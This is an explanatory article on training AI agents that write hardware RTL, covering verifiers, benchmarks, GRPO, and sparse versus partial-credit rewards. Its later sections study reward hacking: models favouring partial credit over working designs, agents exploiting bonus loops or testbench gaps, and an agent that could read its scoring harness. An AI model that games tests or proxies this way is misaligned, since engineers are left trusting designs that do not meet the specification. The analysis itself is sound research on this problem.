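# Dense verifier feedback and sparse final reward for AI agents that design hardware

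## What does a hardware-design agent do, and what can its tools tell it?

A hardware-design agent is a large language model that works on the description of a digital circuit using ordinary chip-engineering tools. It takes a specification or a bug report, writes or edits code, runs a compiler or a simulator, reads the output, and repeats these steps until it submits a design. The code is mostly RTL (register-transfer level), written in a language such as Verilog or SystemVerilog. RTL describes a circuit as registers, which hold their values from one clock tick to the next, and the logic between them, which computes the next values. Other programs turn the RTL into gates, and the gates into a layout that a factory can build.

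A mistake that reaches silicon is expensive because fixing it may require fabricating the chip again. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that looking for mistakes beforehand takes 60 to 70% of a chip's development cost and schedule. The field therefore already has many verifiers, programs that check a design and return a verdict. The final verifier determines whether the agent's design counts as a success, and the others are partial checks that each cover some of its requirements. An agent can receive only a pass or fail at the end of its attempt (a sparse reward), or it can also receive signals that distinguish degrees or stages of progress (dense feedback). Which works better, and for what, depends a good deal on what each check establishes.

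### One arbiter, from specification to acceptance

Suppose two units share one memory port, and the task is to write the arbiter that decides between them. Each unit has a request wire and a grant wire. The specification has three rules. A grant appears exactly one clock cycle after the request. The two grants are never high together. When both units ask at once, the one that did not win last time wins now. The output is "registered", which means that the grant comes straight out of a register and changes only on a clock edge. A correct answer is short:

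```verilog
module arbiter (input clk, input rst,
                input [1:0] req, output reg [1:0] gnt);
  reg last;                    // which unit won most recently
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (rst) begin gnt <= 2'b00; last <= 1'b1; end
    else case (req)
      2'b01:   begin gnt <= 2'b01; last <= 1'b0; end
      2'b10:   begin gnt <= 2'b10; last <= 1'b1; end
      2'b11:   begin gnt <= last ? 2'b01 : 2'b10; last <= ~last; end
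      default: gnt <= 2'b00;
    endcase
endmodule
```

Compiling and elaborating the design is the check that takes the agent the least compute. Compiling parses the text. Elaborating builds the circuit's hierarchy by filling in parameters, setting the width of each signal, connecting ports and making the copies that the code specifies. Elaboration hardly matters for one small module, but the source of a real processor can be a poor guide to the circuit. *Evidence-Guided Repository-Level RTL Repair* (Du, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that the source of the CVA6 processor core instantiates a certain buffer register in only one place, while the elaborated design contains 60 of them.

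The compiler returns errors with line numbers, or nothing if the code compiles. Code that compiles describes some circuit, but not necessarily the right one. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows a model's arithmetic unit that assigns four-bit results to an eight-bit output without specifying the upper four bits. The code compiles, but for a NOT operation, Verilog widens the operand before inverting it, so the upper bits become ones.

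The agent next simulates the design using a testbench, which is code that drives the design with inputs and checks its outputs. Here, the testbench toggles the clock, raises requests and compares the grants with the expected ones in every cycle. The simulator reports whether each test passed, usually with a log line for a mismatch (cycle 3, expected grant 10, got 01), and on request it produces a waveform, which is a record of every signal over time. Simulation is the first check of the design's behaviour, and it covers only the behaviour that the testbench exercises and compares. If the agent had written a simpler arbiter in which unit 0 always wins, it would pass a testbench that never raises both requests together. It would also pass one that raises both but checks only that the grants are never high together.

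Simulation also exposes circuits that produce the right answer in the wrong clock cycle, a kind of error that software programmers seldom meet. Pinckney and colleagues describe a model's attempt to implement the sorting algorithm brick sort. Among other faults, the model's code updated a counter one cycle late at the end of each pass. Sorting N numbers takes N passes, so the result arrived N cycles later than the specification required. A delay like this would not make a program incorrect, but in a circuit it means that whatever reads the output on schedule gets the wrong data.

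Coverage measures how much of the design the tests exercise. During simulation, the tool records which lines ran, which branches went each way and which signals toggled, and it reports the results as percentages. Low coverage means that some of the code was never tested, but high coverage doesn't show that the design is correct. For example, driving all four combinations of the two requests runs every line and branch of the always-unit-0 arbiter, so line and branch coverage reach 100% even though the alternation rule is missing. Coverage counts only existing code, so it can't detect that a rule is missing. It also doesn't measure whether the tests compared the outputs with the right values, which matters more once a training system uses coverage as a reward.

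An equivalence check is a much stricter test that tries to prove formally that two designs behave alike, so it needs a trusted reference design. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) describes a benchmark, VeriThoughts, that runs this check with Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool. The proof covers all input sequences, while a simulation tests only some of them, and a failed proof can yield a counterexample. For the faulty arbiter that always picks unit 0, a short counterexample is to reset the design and then hold both requests high for two cycles. The correct arbiter grants unit 0 and then unit 1, but the faulty one grants unit 0 twice.

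The proof still has limits. Many checks cover only a set number of cycles, so a check that stops at twenty cycles will miss a counter that misfires after a thousand. Proofs also get harder as the number of possible states grows, which is why Zheng and colleagues list scalability among the standing limits of formal methods. The reference may be narrower than the specification. The three rules above don't specify which unit wins the first tie after a reset, but the reference picks unit 0, so a design that picks unit 1 fails the proof even though it obeys every rule. When an agent repairs an existing project, there is often no reference.

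Synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist of gates and registers, or returns an error if the code has no hardware counterpart. It also returns warnings. For example, if the agent had written the choice of winner as unclocked logic and left out the case with no requests, the tool would have added a latch, an unintended storage element, and reported it. Successful synthesis shows that the circuit could be manufactured, but not that it arbitrates correctly.

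From the netlist, the tools estimate power, performance and area (PPA), where performance is the fastest clock speed the slowest path can keep up with. Engineers care about these graded numbers, but they are nearly worthless unless the design is also correct. An arbiter that never grants anything has almost no area, no slow path and almost no power draw, and it never grants both units at once. Correctness therefore has to be a gate, meaning a condition that must hold before any further score counts. The early PPA figures are also only estimates, since placing and routing the logic gates changes them.

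The last check is the final verifier, which is often another simulation, with tests the agent has never seen. Pinckney and colleagues use "testbench" for something the agent may read or write, and "test harness" for the hidden system that does the scoring. An agent can pass every check in its workspace and still fail the final one. A wrong design can also pass the final simulation, since that too is only a set of tests.

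### Rollouts, rewards and GRPO

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first reading of the specification to the submission. The same model produces different rollouts on the same task because it picks each word partly at random. The reward is a number that a program assigns to a rollout. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the design passes the final verifier and 0 if it does not. Reinforcement learning samples rollouts, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the choices in high-scoring rollouts become more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely.

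A score needs something to compare it with. A reward of 1 on a task that the model always solves carries no news, and a reward of 1 on a task that it almost never solves carries a lot. Older methods train a separate value model to predict the reward that an attempt should expect. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one. It samples a group of rollouts for the same task and scores each against the others:

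advantage of a rollout = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Say the model makes eight attempts at the arbiter and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58, so the update makes the passing rollouts more likely and the failing ones less likely. In the basic form, every word of a rollout shares the same advantage. If a rollout chose the right rule for ties but got the reset wrong, the update discourages both choices equally. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task, however close some of the attempts came. Much of the interest in denser signals comes from this problem.

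### Three ways to be dense, and three uses

"Dense" covers at least three different properties, and people who praise or distrust dense feedback do not always mean the same one.

Feedback is dense in value if it reports degrees of success, such as three of four tests passed, where a sparse reward would record a failure. The test pass fraction is the share of tests that one design passes, while the success rate is the share of rollouts whose design passes the final verifier. Feedback is dense in time if it arrives at several steps of the rollout, such as after each compile and each simulation, where a sparse reward arrives once at the end. It is dense in content if it includes diagnostic information, such as the log line with the cycle number and the two grant values.

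Feedback can have some of these three properties without the others. A compiler run after every edit is dense in time and usually in content, but its verdict has only two values. A test pass fraction computed once after submission is dense only in value. *Trace2Skill* (Du and Pinckney, 2026) gives its agent a tool that is dense in all three ways. Up to three times in a rollout, the agent can request a result that includes a partial test count, the phase in which the design failed and a short hint about where to look next. If such a tool helps, that result alone does not show which of the three properties was responsible.

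How the output is used matters just as much. Suppose a simulator log shows that the arbiter passed three of four tests and granted the wrong unit in cycle 3. A training system can convert this result into a reward of 0.75 and use it to change the model's weights. The agent can read the log as an observation and fix the rule for ties, without any change to its weights. A program outside the agent can use the result as a score, keeping this candidate and discarding another that passed only two tests.

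Each use requires different information from the log. A reward has to be a number, so the line about cycle 3 is lost unless someone converts it into one. That line is the useful part for an agent still working on the design, and the 0.75 alone doesn't help it much. Selection requires only that the top candidates be in the right order.

The harm a bad signal does also depends on how it is used. A misleading test that an agent reads may spoil one design. The same test in a training reward can change how the model writes every later design, and in a selection score it does harm only if it ranks a wrong candidate above a right one. Evidence that dense feedback helps in one of these roles is therefore weak evidence about the others. In *Trace2Skill*, for example, Du and Pinckney use verifier output as a final label, as text for the agent and as part of a score for choosing between sets of written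 instructions, but they never train the model's weights.

### The benchmarks, and where the scores stand

Researchers test these agents on shared sets of tasks. VerilogEval and RTLLM are the oldest still in wide use. In both, the agent writes single modules from short specifications, roughly like the arbiter task, and the benchmark simulates the result. Deng and colleagues object in *ACE-RTL* (2026) that such problems demand no sustained reasoning over a realistic design. The scores suggest that the problems also no longer distinguish good systems from better ones.

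CVDP, the benchmark that Pinckney and colleagues at NVIDIA built in 2025, is broader. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems for it, and 783 passed quality control. These span 13 categories, including completing RTL code, fixing bugs, writing testbenches and answering questions. Of the 783, 617 are single-turn, meaning the model gets one prompt and gives one answer. The other 166 are agentic, meaning the agent works in a container with a small repository, where it can inspect files and run tools. In 37 of the agentic problems the agent writes RTL from a specification, in 26 it modifies existing RTL, in 26 it combines existing modules into a new one, and in 11 it debugs. The remaining 66 concern testbenches and assertions (statements about behaviour that a tool can check). The repositories hold only the files relevant to the task, so the agent doesn't have to search for them as it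 would in a real project. The best model at release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34% of the single-turn code-generation problems at the first attempt, but that figure is now out of date.

Yu, Deng and colleagues (June 2026) reported in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* that GPT-5.3, working in a loop of editing, evaluating and repairing, reached 100% on RTLLM 2.0, VerilogEval v2 and all nine of CVDP's code-generating categories. RTLLM and VerilogEval took two iterations each. On the CVDP tasks, the agent scored 23.9% after the first iteration, and it needed 82 iterations to finish the code-completion category. Throughout, it could read the output of the harness that scored it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as convergence under the feedback that the agent had. The result is impressive evidence of what an agent can do with rich feedback,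 but it is a poor measure of whether the designs are right.

In May 2026, Du and Pinckney ran two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 24 of CVDP's long agentic tasks with the final verifier hidden, and each solved 12. These results are quite different from those of Yu and colleagues, but the models, tasks and number of tries also differ, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to hiding the verifier.

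*HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses real repositories instead of miniature ones. Its 417 tasks come from repairs that engineers made in six open-source projects, including the security chip OpenTitan (245 tasks, in a code base of 1.5 million lines) and the processors XiangShan, Ibex and CVA6. The agent gets the whole repository and a bug description, and has six hours to fix the bug. The final verifier returns only pass or fail, based on a simulation that fails on the original code and passes on the engineers' fix.

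In the April 2026 results, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting led with 70.7%, and 45 tasks were not solved by any of the seven models. The newest result, from October 2026, comes from Du and colleagues, whose framework makes the agent reproduce the bug, query the recorded waveform for its cause, and replay the same run after the repair. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 312 of 388 tasks (80%) with the framework and 273 without it. Du and colleagues excluded the other 29 tasks because they could not get them to run in their simulator setup, so the 80% and 70.7% scores are not based on the same set of tasks.

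A high score on one set of repositories does not carry over to another. *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Phoenix-bench, a set of 511 repair tasks from 114 repositories. The best system tested as of May 2026, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, solved 38.6% of them. A patch must make the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that passed before. The original fixes are also large, changing 5.7 hardware code files on average.

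### Why long tasks are hard

Agents working in a big repository have trouble finding the place that needs changing, but pointing them to the right files helps very little. Cui and colleagues examined failed attempts and saw agents edit the file where the symptom appeared instead of the one that held the fault. On Ibex, agents chasing a misreported illegal instruction kept rewriting the controller, where the problem appeared in the logs, although the fault was in the stage that fetches instructions and passes them on. When Zou and colleagues gave their agents the exact list of files that the developers had changed, the share of solved tasks improved by only 1.4%. A file in such a project can hold several modules with dozens of connected signals, so an agent that knows the right file must still work out which connection is wrong and what else must change with it.

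A fix often also requires changes to files that aren't RTL. OpenTitan, for example, describes its registers in configuration files, and scripts generate other files from those. Cui and colleagues found that several agents repaired the RTL correctly but did not update the register descriptions or the generated files, and failed the test. Build dependencies can also prevent a check from running, which leaves the agent without feedback. Of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Flash failed without the waveform framework, 34% had no usable waveform because Du and colleagues could not run the project's own simulation flow in their setup.

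In a pipelined processor, where several instructions are in progress at once, the visible symptom may come a cycle after its cause and in another module. The source code shows every path the design could take, and several explanations will fit it. Du and colleagues argue that an agent can tell them apart only by using the record of the failing run, which is a strong case for feedback that is dense in content. But agents differ greatly in how much feedback they request. In HWE-Bench, the Claude models rarely compiled or simulated anything. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 20 tool calls per task and solved 68.1%, while DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 56.5, with frequent compile checks, and solved 52.0%. The comparison shows that running many checks is no sign that an agent has understood the fault, but not that tools are useless, because the models and the software they ran in both differed.

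Last, the tools take time. An agent can run dozens of small simulations quickly, but a trustworthy PPA figure may require synthesis, placement, routing, timing analysis and power estimation. Yu and colleagues warn that the wait can grow to days or weeks when the task is to optimise a design or the design tools themselves. An agent cannot repeatedly edit and retry against a check that slow, and the check is even less practical for a training system that needs thousands of scored rollouts. Feedback on the qualities engineers ultimately care about therefore tends to be sparse because it takes so long to produce, and the signals fast enough to be dense are mostly the weakest evidence that a design is good.

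## How do pass/fail and partial credit differ in what they teach?

A pass/fail reward from a good final verifier measures the outcome that engineers want, or something close to it, but on hard tasks it usually gives the model nothing to learn from. Partial credit, here a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed, nearly always produces an update, but the update can be in the wrong direction. Short calculations show both problems, and also show that no whole-rollout reward completely eliminates the second.

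### When every rollout fails

If each rollout passes the final verifier with probability p and the training system samples N independent rollouts per task, the probability that none passes is (1 − p)^N. With 16 rollouts, that is about 85% at p = 0.01 and 98% at p = 0.001. When none passes, GRPO has no gradient, so compiling and simulating the 16 attempts does not change the model.

| Chance that one rollout passes | No pass in 8 rollouts | No pass in 16 | No pass in 64 |
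|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Tasks that are too easy have the same problem, since all N rollouts pass with probability p^N. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a paper on training models to write code for AMD's graphics processors, adds this to the probability that all N fail. In its example, with p = 0.06 and eight rollouts, the sum is 61%, so about three groups in five produce no update.

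Passes on hard tasks are rare, but each has a large effect. If one rollout in 16 passes, its advantage is +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. With a pass/fail reward, training on these tasks therefore goes through long stretches without any update and occasionally makes a large one.

It is harder to estimate how much the missing updates hurt performance. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the model's relative performance. But a weaker model fails more problems anyway, so the correlation would probably be strong even if the missing updates did no harm.

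### Remedies that keep the reward sparse

The most direct remedy is to sample more. A training system needs 69 rollouts for an even chance of seeing at least one pass if the pass probability per rollout is p = 0.01, and 693 if p = 0.001. This may be practical for short maths problems, but it mostly isn't for an agent that runs a simulator dozens of times per rollout.

A training system can also discard groups with identical rewards, which carry no training signal, and sample new ones to replace them. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes this approach in DAPO, a variant of GRPO. It makes each update more useful, but the system still spends compute on the discarded rollouts. It also doesn't help with the hardest tasks, because their groups are discarded most often.

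Another approach is to start with easier tasks, hoping that what the model learns from them raises p on the harder ones. The best tasks for this are those the model solves about half the time, because the variance of a pass/fail reward is p(1 − p), which is largest at one half. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this way of choosing tasks on maths problems. In each training step, they drew 24 candidate problems, used a small predictor to estimate the model's chance of solving each, and trained on the six nearest to one half plus two random ones. Compared with ordinary GRPO using the same number of generated tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points for a model with 0.6 billion weights and by 0.8 points for one with 1.5 billion. Choosing at random from the same candidates did not reproduce the gain. However, the gain was small, and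 ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the same accuracy.

If all the available tasks are too hard, they can be made easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes a method that starts each rollout with part of a reference solution and adjusts the length of that part until the model succeeds at a chosen rate. The reward is still pass/fail on the whole solution, and the model gets no gradient for the part it was given. In RTL, this could mean giving the model a module's ports, registers and half its logic, and asking for the rest. The method needs a reference solution for every training task, which is a serious restriction in hardware, though repair benchmarks built from engineers' own fixes would have one.

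Finally, a training system can stop comparing rollouts with the group's mean. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes a fixed advantage of +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, so when all sixteen rollouts in a group fail, training lowers the probability of each. The paper proves that, on average, updates from these groups raise the chance of at least one pass in a group. But the average update shrinks roughly in proportion to the pass rate p. On a task with p = 0.001, it is tiny compared with the noise from lowering the probability of sixteen arbitrary failures, and those failures give the model very little information about which of the countless other designs to write.

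These remedies all find or create passes, or make better use of the few that occur, but none can distinguish one failed design from another.

### Four designs that all fail

Partial credit can do that. Suppose the task is a multiplier that accepts a new pair of numbers every clock cycle and delivers each product four cycles later. The natural solution is a pipeline, which works on several multiplications at once. The test suite has five tests: one multiplies a single pair, three raise the reset signal in the middle of a multiplication and check that no stale result comes out, and one feeds in a new pair every cycle.

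The model makes four attempts, which pass 0%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the tests. Under pass/fail, all four rewards are 0, so all four advantages are also 0. Under partial credit, the mean reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.296, so the advantages are about −1.52, −0.17, +0.51 and +1.18.

| Design | Tests passed | Advantage under pass/fail | Advantage under partial credit | What it needs |
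|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 0 of 5 | 0 | −1.52 | Code that compiles |
| Pipeline whose valid flags ignore the reset | 2 of 5 | 0 | −0.17 | One more line |
| One multiplication at a time, one reset case wrong | 3 of 5 | 0 | +0.51 | A different architecture |
| One multiplication at a time | 4 of 5 | 0 | +1.18 | A different architecture |

The design with the highest score works on one pair for four cycles and ignores anything that arrives in the meantime. It can't pass the last test, and no small edit would fix that. The design with the right architecture lacks one line in its reset code, and because three of the five tests involve a reset, it scores only 0.4. The update makes the first design much more likely and the second, which is nearly correct, slightly less likely. It changes the probability in the right direction only for the design that doesn't compile.

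Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse because it removes the scale of the differences. If the suite had fifty tests and the four designs passed 0, 2, 3 and 4 of them, the advantages would be the same as above. A group of designs that fail almost every test moves the model as strongly as a group of nearly finished ones. Subtracting the mean without dividing would at least make the update from the weak group smaller.

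This problem also arises in software. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in Python, where the task is to compute, for each number in a grid, the product of all the others. One program multiplied all the numbers together and divided by each in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before the huge integers made it time out. Another program took a more promising approach but failed every test because of a logical error. Li and colleagues measured how often such conflicts occur within a group and found them to be common.

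One fix is to give some tests more weight. *Beyond Binary* (2026) treats the ordinary test pass fraction as a special case in which all tests have equal weight, even though they differ in difficulty. In the multiplier example, the pipeline outscores the one-at-a-time design if the last test counts for more than three of the others combined. With a weight of 5, the pipeline gets 6/9 and the other design gets 4/9. Weighting works here because we already know which test separates the two architectures. An engineer setting weights for thousands of training tasks would have to guess them or estimate them from how often models pass each test.

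### Reliable failure against occasional success

The problem so far has been that partial credit ranks failures badly. Even when it ranks individual designs sensibly, it can also change which behaviour is best in the long run. For example, suppose a task has ten tests and a model can adopt one of two habits. Habit A always produces a design that passes 8 tests. Habit B produces a design that passes all 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise one that passes only 2.

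| | Expected test pass fraction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Habit A | 0.8 | 0 |
| Habit B | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 | 0.3 |

A model trained to maximise the test pass fraction should learn habit A, which never produces a working design, while one trained on pass/fail should learn habit B.

An identity in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) helps explain this. Partial credit based on the highest threshold a program reaches equals the average of several pass/fail rewards, one for each threshold. With ten tests, the fraction of tests passed is the average of ten rewards, for passing at least one test, at least two, and so on up to all ten. Habit A earns the first eight every time. Habit B earns the first two every time and the other eight only 30% of the time. Passing all ten tests, the goal engineers care about, has a tenth of the weight.

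A common fix is to add a bonus b for passing every test. Habit A's expected reward is still 0.8, and habit B's is now 0.44 + 0.3b. Habit B's is higher if 0.44 + 0.3b > 0.8, which requires a bonus greater than 1.2. A complete pass then earns a total reward of more than 2.2, compared with 0.8 for the design that passes eight tests.

The required bonus depends on the success rate, and it grows quickly as tasks get harder. If habit B succeeded only 3% of the time, its expected test pass fraction would be 0.224 and the bonus would have to exceed 19.2. Nobody knows these probabilities in advance. A very large bonus does little harm in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation limits its effect, but a bonus of any size makes no difference in a group where every rollout fails. At p = 0.01 with 16 rollouts, 85% of groups fail completely, and the partial scores alone determine their updates.

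Even a reward under which a correct design is clearly best can hold the model back. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified model with one task, a fixed list of possible outputs and exact gradients. In the simplest version, the score that determines an output's probability grows at a rate equal to

(current probability of the output) × (its reward − the average reward)

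Suppose half of the model's designs are broken and earn 0, 49.9% are mediocre and earn 0.8, and 0.1% are correct and earn 1. The average reward is about 0.4. The mediocre design's score then grows at a rate of about 0.2, more than 300 times faster than the correct design's rate of about 0.0006. The model soon produces the mediocre design almost every time, which raises the average reward to nearly 0.8 and leaves the correct design only about 0.2 above it. Shang and colleagues prove that this kind of stall can last arbitrarily long. They also show that giving mediocre outputs a low reward, as pass/fail does, can speed up learning.

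This is an argument for pass/fail, but it depends heavily on the simplified model's exact gradients, which let a correct design with a probability of 0.1% contribute to every update. In a real training system with 16 rollouts per task, 98% of groups would contain no correct design, and the model would learn nothing from them under pass/fail. Shang and colleagues draw a narrower practical lesson, that partial credit can be harmful if the model starts out noticeably more likely to produce partly correct outputs than fully correct ones. Unfortunately, that condition holds for most tasks where anyone would want partial credit.

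### Paying for progress without changing the goal

An older way of adding guidance provably leaves the best policy unchanged. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action, so a language model with a given set of weights is one. Adding extra rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping, and careless shaping can teach the learner to collect those rewards instead of reaching the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the main theorem in this area, describes a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, riding in circles earns more points than arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles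 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Similarly, a hardware agent that earned a bonus whenever a failing test began to pass, and lost nothing when the test broke again, could keep collecting bonuses by repeatedly fixing and breaking one line.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, where a state is the situation after some number of steps. For a hardware agent, Φ might be the test pass fraction of the current code. Each step from a state s to the next state s′ then earns the extra reward

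F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem states that, for any choice of Φ, every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The reason is fairly simple. The extra terms lower the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

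Without discounting (γ = 1), the theorem also requires that every rollout eventually reach a final state with no further rewards and a potential of zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why the final potential must be zero. An agent starts in a state with a potential of 0 and chooses between a goal with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 100. If the designer gives the first goal a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, the undiscounted totals become 1,000 and 110, and the agent learns to choose the goal with no reward.

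This condition is easy to break in a hardware environment. Suppose a training system rewards the agent for the change in test pass fraction after every edit but makes no correction at submission. The rewards add up to the final fraction minus the starting one, so they amount to partial credit spread across the edits, and training again favors habit A. To satisfy the theorem, the system has to subtract the whole remaining potential when the agent submits.

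If it does take it back, another difficulty appears. Over a rollout with T steps and no discounting, the extra rewards are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀)

When the shaping terms are summed over a rollout, the intermediate potentials cancel, and Φ(s_T) is zero. All rollouts of a task start from the same state s₀, so shaping adds the same constant to each of their total rewards. GRPO in its basic form compares only these totals. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, and the standard deviation doesn't change. The shaped reward therefore gives the same advantages as the unshaped one, and a group in which every rollout fails still produces no gradient.

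For example, suppose an agent has to repair code that passes 20% of its tests. In one rollout, its first edit raises the pass rate to 80%, its second lowers it to 40%, and it submits. The extra rewards are +0.6 and −0.4 for the edits and −0.4 for submitting, a total of −0.2. In another rollout, the agent makes one useless edit, which earns 0, and submits, which earns −0.2. Both rollouts have the same total, so a method that compares whole rollouts can't distinguish them. A method that credits individual steps can encourage the first edit of the first rollout and discourage the second.

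Shaping of this kind can therefore help only if the training method assigns credit step by step. Many older methods keep a table of estimates of the future reward from each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that adding the shaping rewards has the same effect on such a learner as adding Φ to its initial estimates. The potential gives the learner a better first guess about how promising each state is. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so shaping cannot help it in this way.

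Singh and colleagues describe one way to add step-level credit to GRPO. They cut each answer into six segments, sample continuations from each cut to estimate how likely the model is to reach a correct result from there, and credit each segment with the change in that estimate. The intermediate estimates cancel in the same way when the changes are added up, but words in different segments now get different weights, which a single reward for the whole answer could not achieve. The method requires additional sampling. For a hardware agent, a simulation after each edit could supply a rougher potential with much less computation.

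Step-level credit can also undo the protection given by the theorem of Ng and colleagues, which is about policies that maximise the sum of the rewards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses a version of GRPO that treats every step as a separate sample and standardises up to 200 step rewards together, taken from about four rollouts of 50 steps. The shaping terms still cancel over each rollout, but dividing by the spread of the individual step rewards can turn small fluctuations in the potential into very large advantages. The paper reports advantages of 5 to 9 in size, whereas four whole-rollout rewards could not have produced one above about 1.7. A method that rescales each step like this no longer maximises the sum of the rewards, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

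### When a proxy counts as hackable

The conflict between habits A and B is an instance of reward hacking, which loosely means doing well on a proxy in a way that does badly on the outcome that the proxy stands for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The two are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

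J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other, and unhackable otherwise. Going from habit B to habit A raises the test pass fraction from 0.44 to 0.8 but lowers the success rate from 0.3 to 0, so the test pass fraction is hackable with respect to pass/fail.

Whether pass/fail and partial credit conflict depends on which policies are compared. If every policy were deterministic and there were only one task, they would not conflict, because no failing design can pass a larger fraction of the tests than a passing one. The conflict appears when policies are random, as language models are, or when a single model has to handle many tasks and can trade a few complete solutions for many partial ones.

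Skalse and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Over the set of all random policies, two non-constant reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't change this. However, any finite set of policies that differ in what they do has pairs of reward functions that are unhackable even though they rank the policies differently in some respect.

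For GRPO with whole-rollout rewards, every reward that can teach the model something from a group of failures is hackable with respect to pass/fail. To produce an update from a group in which every design fails, the reward has to give two failing designs, X and Y, different scores. If X scores higher, a policy that always produces X has a higher expected score than one that produces Y most of the time and a correct design the rest of the time, as long as the correct design is rare enough. The first policy scores higher even though it never succeeds and the second sometimes does. This holds for any finite bonus for a full pass, since a larger bonus only means that the correct design has to be rarer.

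This is less serious than it sounds, because the definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, and training may never produce either one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and note that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what people worry about in practice. It requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below that of the reference policy. By this standard, a model that starts with habit B and ends up with habit A has hacked its reward, but a model that never solved the task to begin with has not.

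The same example suggests that checking a proxy before training can miss a problem. Under habit B, every design passes either all the tests or two of them, so the fraction of tests passed is perfectly correlated with the pass/fail result. An engineer who measured the correlation on rollouts from that model would find nothing wrong, but training on the fraction could still lead to habit A.

Pass/fail rewards can also be hacked, because the final verifier is itself usually a proxy for the specification. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If its reward covers two of them, no hacking is possible among policies that simply clean a fixed set of rooms. If the reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better. A testbench that omits some of a design's requirements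 can fail in the same way, and agents do exploit such gaps. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and they recommend validating a policy trained on a learned reward before deployment. In chip design, that means checking the finished RTL against requirements that the training reward did not cover.

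## How do RTL training systems turn tool output into a reward?

Most systems that train models to write RTL give their highest reward to designs that pass the tests. They differ in how much reward a failing design can get, and in whether some passing designs can get more than others. CodeV-R1 has the simplest reward, 1 or 0, and scores about as well as the systems with graded rewards. The benefit of partial credit is hard to judge because most of the systems that give it were never trained without it.

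### A pass/fail reward from random simulation

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Verilog from a description. The reward is 1 if the response has the required format (reasoning first, then code) and the design behaves like a reference design. Otherwise, it is 0.

The system compares the two designs by simulating them. A program first uses Yosys to read the reference's ports and find its clock and reset signals, because a testbench that mishandles these signals can't test the rest of the circuit. It then feeds the same random inputs to both designs and compares the outputs. A circuit without a clock gets 100 sequences of 1,000 inputs. A clocked circuit gets 100 sequences of 500 cycles with a proper reset at the start, then another 100 with resets at random moments.

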